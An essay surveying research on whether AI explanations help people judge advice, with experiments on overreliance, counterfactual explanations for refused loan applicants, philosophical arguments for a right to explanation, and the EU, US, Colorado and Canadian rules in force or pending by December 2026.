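How much the person adds depends heavily on their own ability at the task. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 people to do one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. One group worked alone, a second saw an AI's answer for each item, and a third saw both the answers and warnings about the kinds of item on which the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers simulated the AI so that 22 of its 30 answers (73 per cent) were right for each participant, but told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate.

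*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two of these tasks. In the hotel review task, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was no better than the AI alone (augmentation without synergy). In the bird task, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was also better than the AI alone. The figures for people with the AI appear to come from the group that saw the warnings.

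A short calculation shows how well people must have chosen when they and the AI disagreed. It treats both tasks as two-way choices and assumes that errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no likelier to fail on an item the person gets wrong. It also assumes that people keep an answer they share with the AI. If the person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

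D = h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)

If the person picks the right answer in a share r of those disagreements, their accuracy together is

T = ha + rD

On the reviews, the person and the AI are both right in 0.55 × 0.73 = 40.2 per cent of cases and disagree in 47.7 per cent. To reach 69 per cent accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in (69 − 40.2)/47.7, or about 60 per cent, of the disagreements. The table gives the same calculation for the birds and for a hypothetical AI that is 95 per cent accurate on the reviews.

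| | Hotel reviews | Birds | Reviews, imaginary stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% | 55% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% | 95% |
| Share of cases with a disagreement | 47.7% | 35.7% | 45.5% |
| Disagreements the person settled rightly | 60% | 86% | – |
| Disagreements settled rightly by a fixed rule | 69% (always follow the AI) | 61% (always keep one's own answer) | 94% (always follow the AI) |

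On the reviews, people chose only a little better than a coin toss, and worse than if they had always followed the AI. On the birds, they chose far better than either fixed rule. The percentages are rough. Participants had ten bird species to choose from, so the person and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. Counting those cases lowers the two bird figures to about 76 and 54 per cent, which doesn't change the result of the comparison. The errors were also not independent, because the researchers had deliberately concentrated the AI's mistakes in certain groups of items.

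The warnings help explain the difference. One warning was about two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People who saw the AI's answers without the warning did worse on these birds than people working alone, but those who saw the warning did not. People could tell the woodpeckers apart themselves, so once they knew the AI was unreliable, they could rely on their own better judgment. On the reviews, the warnings brought no significant improvement on the items they applied to, even though anyone who learns that an AI is right about a fifth of such reviews can be right about four-fifths by choosing the opposite answer. A participant who reversed the AI's answer at every warning and followed it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

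People who are more accurate than an AI do not necessarily improve with its help. On the satellite images, people were right about 90 per cent of the time without help, and neither the AI nor the warnings significantly changed their overall score.

### How the bar rises with the system's accuracy

The last column of the table shows what happens when the system improves and the person does not. In 1,000 reviews, the person and the 95 per cent AI would disagree about 455 times, and the person would be right in only about 28 of those disagreements. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the person must choose correctly in more than 94 per cent of the disagreements. An explanation would have to help the person find most of those 28 cases, and hardly ever lead them to reject the AI's correct answer in the other 427.

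The possible gain in accuracy also shrinks. A person who settled every disagreement correctly would have raised accuracy to 88 per cent with the 73 per cent AI, and would raise it to just under 98 per cent with the 95 per cent AI.

People often fail to follow an AI system that is much more accurate than they are. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues against judging systems by accuracy alone, citing an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues on hotel reviews. People were right 55.5 per cent of the time unaided and the AI was right 86 per cent of the time, yet people kept their first answer in 72 per cent of their disagreements with it. On the assumptions above, the AI would have been right in about 83 per cent of all the disagreements.

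The calculation gives some support to the three-stage proposal, which holds that explanations for building appropriate trust matter most when AI and people perform equally well. If both are equally accurate, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer each settle half the disagreements correctly, so any ability to tell right from wrong advice adds accuracy. As the gap in accuracy widens in either direction, people need more of this ability to do better than always relying on the more accurate of the two. The calculation shows only how much of it they need, and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations provide it.

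### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 resulting effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of about 0.5 is considered medium-sized.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation of +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (synergy of −0.23). Synergy was +0.46 where people were the stronger party and −0.54 where the AI was. People improved most over their unaided scores when the AI was stronger, but they still fell short of what it would have achieved without them.

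In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding whether to trust the AI's answer or their own. The bird and review figures fit this, though the rising bar would produce part of the split even if everyone were equally good at making that choice.

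Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy. The researchers concluded that the field might put less effort into explanations and confidence displays. Two features of the data weaken that conclusion. The explanations varied widely in kind, so some may have helped and others harmed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and used fairly simple classifiers, with results that varied enormously between experiments.

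*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, addresses the second problem. Its AI agents searched for, read and extracted data from experiments on generative AI, and will add new experiments as they appear. The first published run covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers and barely overlaps with the earlier set. Augmentation was +0.53. Synergy was −0.35, although only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The basic pattern has therefore held with far more capable systems.

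The result for explanations did change. Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed significantly greater augmentation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory and say it does not establish cause, because experiments with explanations may also differ from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI systems.

Even if explanations did cause the improvement, they may not have helped anyone recognise a mistake. Augmentation measures how much better people perform with AI than alone. When the AI is better than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise augmentation, even an explanation that makes its wrong answers as persuasive as its right ones. To show whether explanations help people judge advice or just persuade them to follow it, an experiment has to report how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

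### More agreement, but no better at rejecting wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its 240 participants, who had experience of buying or assessing used cars, each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and said whether the price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose listings on which advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right three times out of four, as judged against three car experts. Half the participants also saw a short written explanation of the advice.

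When given explanations, people followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent without them. They rejected wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases, compared with 40.0 per cent without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy rose because the advice was usually right and they agreed with it more. But even the best-performing group was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, while following the AI every time would have given 75 per cent. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to discard a correct answer as to correct a wrong one.

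The researchers also tested another kind of transparency by showing half the participants two partial verdicts next to the overall one, the first based only on the photographs and the second only on the specifications. People treated agreement between the two as a sign that the advice was sound, though the researchers had selected the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether the partial verdicts agreed or not. Disagreement had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Seeing the partial verdicts made participants less likely to reject wrong advice, which they did in 35.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.9 per cent without them.

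In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made no clear difference. Their 208 participants judged an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they could use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict with a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had worked from.

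Participants accepted 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the incorrect ones, so they distinguished between them considerably. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed those rates, but explanations did change how people worked. Among participants without an explanation, 83 per cent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with explanations. People seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the evidence. Participants said they based their decisions on the documents more often than on anything else, including the AI's explanation. Because every participant had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents contributed, but Warren and colleagues think they made up for the differences between the explanations.

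### Answers that are cheap to check

The documents let people check whether the answer was true, which an account of the AI's reasoning often does not. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this difference separates the few successful experiments from the many failures. According to the paper, an explanation helps a person and an AI together do better than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

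Their examples use the same kind of explanation, highlighted text, on two tasks. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads it can see that the answer is right. In the second, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it later calls the film terrible. The highlighted words give a believable reason for a wrong answer, and the reader can discover the error only by reading the whole review, which the AI was meant to spare them. A person can also make the opposite mistake and reject a right answer because the AI explained it badly.

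Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. The explanation allowed this in five, and in all five, people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves when the results were already known. Testing whether explanations help by making answers easier to check required an experiment that varied only the difficulty of checking.

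Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They start from the idea that people weigh effort against reward. A person who sees an AI's answer can accept it without effort, check it, or redo the task. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. The researchers think that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that were this hard to check. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists the ingredients as its explanation, a person checking the answer has to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

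Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so to check a suggestion they only had to follow the path and see whether it did. The mazes were 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.

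People who saw only the AI's suggestion overrelied on it more on the medium mazes than on the small ones, as one would expect if checking had become more tiresome. The drawn path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the other two sizes. The researchers had predicted that it would also help on the medium mazes, so the result only partly supports their account. In pilot tests, people had solved 83.5 per cent of the mazes unaided, close to the AI's 80 per cent. Similar accuracy was therefore not enough to make explanations useful, and the task also had to be much harder to do than to check.

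In further experiments, explanations that were easier to use reduced overreliance more. A path drawn on the maze is much easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. The conditions in all these experiments were favourable because a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake. A language model can argue fluently for a false conclusion, and the mistake in its argument can be much harder to see than a path drawn through a wall.

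Fok and Weld compare the mazes to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which nobody knows a fast general way to find a solution but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. Small changes to a task can make checking harder. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them shows that the exit is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. An AI's answer may also be right even when a check shows that its argument fails. If its path goes through a wall, there might still be a valid path to the same exit.

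When an answer is easy to check, even a poor AI system can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80 per cent of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10 per cent correctly. If the person can always recognise the AI's correct answers, they can accept those and identify the remaining images alone, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent.

A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation, because the aim is to learn what the model relied on. For someone deciding whether to follow a single answer, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than whether the person can check the answer. If the AI picked an exit by some other method and a separate program then drew the path, the path would be unfaithful, but it would prove the answer just as well. A faithful list of the facts that most influenced a credit score does not show the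 officer whether the score is right.

When an answer is easy to check, the need for an explanation also depends less on how capable the person is relative to the system. Someone who is very bad at solving large mazes may still be able to check a path through one. It is harder to say how far this holds for work that people could not have done at all, a problem that arises in overseeing very capable systems.

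### Whether people bother to check

Being able to check an answer helps only if people do check it. As a system improves, each check becomes less likely to find an error. Suppose that catching a wrong decision would save the bank $1,000 and that a check always finds the error. Checking a system that is right 75 per cent of the time is then worth up to $250 per case. At 95 per cent accuracy it is worth up to $50, and at 99.9 per cent up to $1. An explanation may therefore be worth the time it takes to read for the first system but not for the last.

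Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate and can investigate to find out the truth. Investigating takes effort C, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, so it is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter investigates only when the signal leaves them less than 90 per cent sure. A more precise AI leaves them in doubt less often, so they investigate less and miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Joint accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter investigates everyone, and when the AI never errs, but it is lower in between. The result for a useless AI depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth.

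To test the prediction, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability, for which real test scores existed. Some recruiters worked without AI. The rest received recommendations, without explanations, from an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, and the instructions stated how accurate it was.

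Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3 per cent of the time. The weaker AI raised that by 3.1 percentage points and the better AI by 2.1. Recruiters therefore did slightly worse with the better AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). It approached or reached the usual threshold for significance only on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent no extra time.

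Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters in this experiment should have followed the AI more if accuracy was the only goal. Recruiters using a system that was right 85 per cent of the time were themselves right only about 74 per cent of the time. Even those with a perfect system reached only about 85 per cent, because they sometimes overrode it. People often cite the experiment as evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and recruiters may have reacted to this wording instead of to how good the systems were.

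Both readings can be right, because the recruiters with the better AI put in too little effort to catch its mistakes but still overrode it often enough to add many of their own. An explanation could have helped them only by making the AI's rare mistakes quick to spot, and it's hard to see how one could do that when the task is to judge someone's mathematical ability from a résumé.

### What a loan officer can check

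A loan officer also cannot verify, when deciding, whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld use lending to criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the AI's recommendation turned out to be right. Suppose a model recommends approving two identical applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, the officer was right to follow the model in the first case and wrong in the second, although nothing distinguished the two applications at the time. Fok and Weld instead propose judging reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, given what the person could know. By this standard, if a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI 99.999 per cent, following the AI is appropriate even when it turns out to be wrong.

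On this definition, the officer mostly needs to know where the model does well and where it does badly. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who usually trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, because they know it exposes snow badly. The warnings about woodpeckers provided the same kind of knowledge. Such knowledge comes from testing the system on many cases, and an account of how the system reached a particular output can't replace it.

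Even if a model predicts repayment far better than a loan officer does, the officer can leave the prediction to the model and still check the information that went into it. If the model took the applicant's income from a photographed payslip, an explanation that shows the figure beside the photograph lets the officer find a misreading in seconds. The officer may also know something that the model doesn't, such as that the applicant has just signed a contract for a better job. An explanation that lists the facts the model used would reveal the omission.

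Some evidence supports dividing the work this way. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed greater augmentation and synergy than the other experiments. That analysis was exploratory too, and few researchers have tested the idea directly. Of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis, only three had assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance.

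## Explanations owed to people affected by decisions

A developer can change a lending model and a loan officer can overrule it, but the applicant can do neither. Most of what the applicant learns about the decision comes from a letter written by the organisation that refused the loan. An explanation helps the applicant mainly if it points to something they can do next.

### What a refused applicant can do

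Suppose a loan applicant earns $52,000 and has two late payments on record from the past two years. The bank's model gives the applicant 32 points, and the bank requires 40. One of the late payments belongs to a stranger with the same name, and without it the applicant would have scored 42 and got the loan. To discover the mistake, the applicant has to know which facts the bank used and where it got them, but not how the model weighs them.

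If the record is correct, an applicant who wants to qualify next time needs to know which changes would be enough. An applicant who appeals needs different information, because they have to give a reason to reverse the decision. They might argue that the bank overlooked a signed contract for a better job, or that it counted a fact that lenders may not lawfully consider. Knowing that $8,000 more income would have been enough doesn't give them such a reason, unless the bank had the income wrong.

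A letter that reports only a low credit score is no help with any of this.

### The smallest change that would have altered the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out three aims for explanations to affected people: to help them understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result. It proposes counterfactual explanations for all three, partly because a lender can produce one for an opaque model without publishing the model or expecting the applicant to follow its calculations.

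The method is training in reverse. To train a model, a computer holds the facts about past applicants fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts one applicant's facts until the score reaches the target:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's real facts, x′ for the altered facts, f(x′) for the score the altered facts would get, y′ for the target score, and d for the distance between the real and altered facts. The computer raises λ, the weight given to missing the target, step by step until it finds an x′ that is near x and whose score is close enough to the target.

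Dollars and late payments have no common unit, so somebody has to define "near". Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact k, meaning the median gap between people's values and the middle value. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The measure also tends to change a few facts and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short.

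The points table shows how much depends on this definition. Suppose the median absolute deviation for late payments is 1 and any score of 40 or more meets the target. The table compares a bank whose applicants' incomes vary widely with one whose applicants earn similar amounts.

| Change | New score | Distance, varied incomes (MAD $12,000) | Distance, similar incomes (MAD $6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
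| $8,000 more income | 40 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/6 = 1.33 |
| One fewer late payment | 42 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

Both banks apply the same scoring rule to the same applicant, yet one would cite income in its explanation and the other would cite late payments. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the nearest change is not always the most helpful, and suggest offering several. That would help here because the applicant may do better to wait than to look for a better-paid job. Late payments can't be undone, but the points table counts only those from the past two years.

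Each counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. A new job that pays $8,000 more would reset the applicant's job tenure, and a model that counts tenure might refuse them again. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because they think it would be extremely hard for lenders to build and convey an accurate model of how such facts affect each other. An applicant who has done everything the letter suggested may also be refused if the bank has retrained its lending model in the meantime.

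Counterfactuals can sometimes reveal discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score. The network would have predicted an average grade for one black student, who scored 28 on the test, if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. This shows that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, although the same network made their predictions, so an explanation that leaves out race doesn't show that race made no difference. They think large statistical analyses are likely to work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

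### Reasons for decisions that are already good

Several philosophers have argued that people have a claim to the reasons for decisions that affect them, even if those reasons never expose an error. On this view, a bank should explain its decisions even if tests show that its model is highly accurate.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a set of abilities that people need to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to pursue those interests within an institution. People use these abilities to plan ahead, for example to meet a lender's standards, and to respond to past decisions, for example by recognising that the lender has broken its own rules and holding it to account. They cannot easily opt out of credit, employment or public benefits, so they have a strong interest in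 being able to deal with the institutions that control them. On this view, an applicant who is refused a loan needs to know what caused the refusal, what rule the lender applied, and why the lender considers it a good rule.

Bram Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that people shape their lives by learning which of their actions lead to which results. When an opaque system makes a life-changing decision about them, they lose part of that knowledge and can no longer pursue their goals effectively. If every bank refuses someone a loan without giving a reason, that person can't tell whether to save more, change jobs or move to a cheaper town, even if every refusal is correct by the banks' standards.

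A good counterfactual would address much of Vaassen's concern, but only if it names something the applicant can change. A true explanation that cites a person's age gives them no more control over the result, although it may spare them some wasted effort. Lenders also worry that applicants will game a rule once they know it. If a model rewards people for keeping several bank accounts, for example, applicants may open accounts without becoming any more likely to repay. Lenders have less to fear from explaining a rule about debt, because someone who pays off debts to qualify becomes a safer borrower. Their objection is therefore stronger when the model relies on factors that merely correlate with repayment than when it relies on factors that make people repay.

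In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that those who use computational systems to govern others must follow legitimate procedures and have proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether they do. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions and the tools they used to make them. They owe this explanation primarily to the political community as a whole, rather than to each person they make decisions about.

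These arguments require different documents. Vredenburgh's applicant needs the bank's rules and their rationale, while Vaassen's needs to know which changes would affect the decision. Lazar's community needs to know who authorised the system, for what purpose and within what limits, and letters to individual applicants would not provide this information. A bank could tell every refused applicant exactly what would have changed the decision while nobody outside the bank knew whether it was entitled to use the model.

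All three arguments leave open how much loss is acceptable for the sake of explanations. An interpretable model could give every applicant reasons, but if it refused many more people who would have repaid, some applicants would lose loans they should have had. The interests Vredenburgh and Vaassen describe are strong enough to need weighing against that loss, but neither obviously outweighs it in every case.

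### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues object that people demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019), they review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people who make them. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's debts when the applicant's accent made the difference. People still accept explanations in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons, a way of understanding behavior that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should resemble these everyday explanations, and that rules requiring explanations of a system's inner workings may be stricter than is necessary or helpful.

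Jocelyn Maclure replies in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021) that comparing a single human mind with a single neural network leaves out the institutions in which people make decisions. Courts, banks and public offices keep records, require written grounds, let colleagues disagree and provide appeals, and these practices make up for some of the weaknesses of individual reasoning. An organisation may remove these practices when it automates an official's decisions. Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He adds that they may often do this better by institutional means than by technical ones.

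In *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* (2022), Uwe Peters points to another difference between human and AI explanations. People who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards. A bank officer who tells an applicant that the bank refuses anyone with two late payments will find it awkward to approve the next such applicant, so giving the reason makes it a more accurate account of how the officer decides. When a post-hoc method produces the same sentence for a neural network, the sentence doesn't change how the network decides, although the applicant may assume that it does. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) also defend a double standard in some situations, and automated transport is one of their main examples.

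Zerilli and colleagues make a strong case against requiring a bank to disclose its network's weights, but they still want the bank to give everyday reasons for its decisions. Peters points out that such reasons, when produced by a machine, may lack the commitment that makes them valuable when people give them. The bank could supply that commitment by treating the reasons in its letters as binding. For instance, it could promise to approve an applicant who comes back after making the change it asked for.

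### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract. In those cases the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

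For years lawyers disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it did not, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding part of the text. The question reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, through a dispute over a phone contract. The court decided the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025.

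An Austrian phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The agency also argued that trade secrets protected it from having to disclose more.

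The court held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, since most people could not understand either. The duty applies however complex the system is. The judges added that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

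CK's case also raised the problem of how to check such an explanation. An expert for the Austrian court wanted the agency to provide its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could test the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead ruled that an organisation that considers such material secret, or that cannot share it without revealing other people's data, must give it to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An applicant who suspects that an explanation is false may therefore depend on an official to find out.

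The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court reads this condition broadly. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, as a legal article on Mondaq explains, the court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on the score. The right may still not apply if a loan officer really weighs the applicant's case.

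The EU's AI Act fills part of that gap. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that based a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final choice. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

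It is less clear when applicants can use this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, lists no exception for explanations. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the main duties for such systems. For credit scoring, both now apply from 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation already applies, but the category of systems it covers has no legal effect until then. If a refused applicant invoked the right today, the bank would probably raise this point. Systems on the market before December 2027 may also stay outside the Act unless their designs change significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

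In the United States, lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning was common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. It must also state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests giving no more than about four reasons and doesn't require the lender to explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a copy and dispute any errors.

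The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if the real reason is not on it. The bureau withdrew a large batch of its guidance in May 2025, but a lender's duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which apply with or without the circulars.

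Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), was signed in May and covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. After an adverse outcome, the organisation using the system has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request details of the system and the types and sources of data it used, how to correct wrong data, and how to get human review. It has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

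Colorado's statute does not expressly require the organisation to give the consumer the main reasons for the decision, but whoever reviews the decision must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. An applicant may therefore have to ask for a review before anyone outside the developer examines those factors. Lenders must still give the reasons that federal law requires, and they can use the federal notice to satisfy Colorado's law if it contains what both laws require.

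Colorado's duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November, and California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January. Colorado's attorney general must write detailed rules by the same date. These were still in draft in late October, when Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) asked for at least another twelve months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must first give an organisation 60 days to correct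 any violation that can still be corrected. The law gives the applicant no new right to sue.

Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, will require banks and insurers to explain their models to their own reviewers and managers and to the federal financial supervisor. It will not require a letter to the applicant. The supervisor published the guideline in September 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 May 2027. Institutions will have to keep track of their models, rate the risk of each, document how it works, and have people who did not build it review it.

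The table shows who owes an explanation to whom, and what triggers the duty.

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that controls the data | The affected person, on request | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| EU AI Act | The organisation using the system | The affected person, on request | A harmful decision that relies on a high-risk system |
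| US credit rules | The lender | The applicant | A refusal or other adverse action, by a person or a model |
| Colorado | The organisation using the system | The consumer | An adverse outcome that a system materially influenced |
| Canada's guideline | The bank or insurer | Its reviewers and the supervisor | Use of a model, with more scrutiny for riskier ones |

The four duties to affected people don't depend on how capable the system is. A bank must send the same letter whether it uses a points table or a network that predicts repayment better than any loan officer. Under Canada's guideline, complexity and autonomy can raise a model's risk rating, so a more capable system may face more scrutiny. The US credit rules avoid the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticise, because a lender must give reasons even if no machine took part in the decision.

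### The bank chooses the explanation

A bank may benefit from sending an applicant a misleading explanation, because an applicant who finds nothing to object to will not appeal, whereas a developer who gets a misleading explanation has reason to look for a better one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests.

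Their main reason is that there is often no single correct explanation for the applicant to demand. Suppose a model deducts 20 points when an applicant has both a low income and a recent late payment, but nothing for either alone. One method starts from the applicant's file and removes each fact separately. Removing either one restores all 20 points, so each appears responsible for the full deduction. Another method starts from a file with neither fact and adds each separately. Neither addition changes the score, so neither fact appears responsible. A third method, the one behind SHAP, averages each fact's effect over the orders in which the facts could be added, and assigns 10 points to each. All three calculations are correct for the same model.

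The bank can choose among such methods, and it can also choose each method's settings, such as the comparison group or the measure of distance. Bordt and colleagues argue that this gives an interested party enough freedom to produce explanations that neither the applicant nor an examiner can contest, even without deliberately manipulating any particular method. A bank that would rather not discuss its use of postcodes could choose whichever method attributes little of the decision to them.

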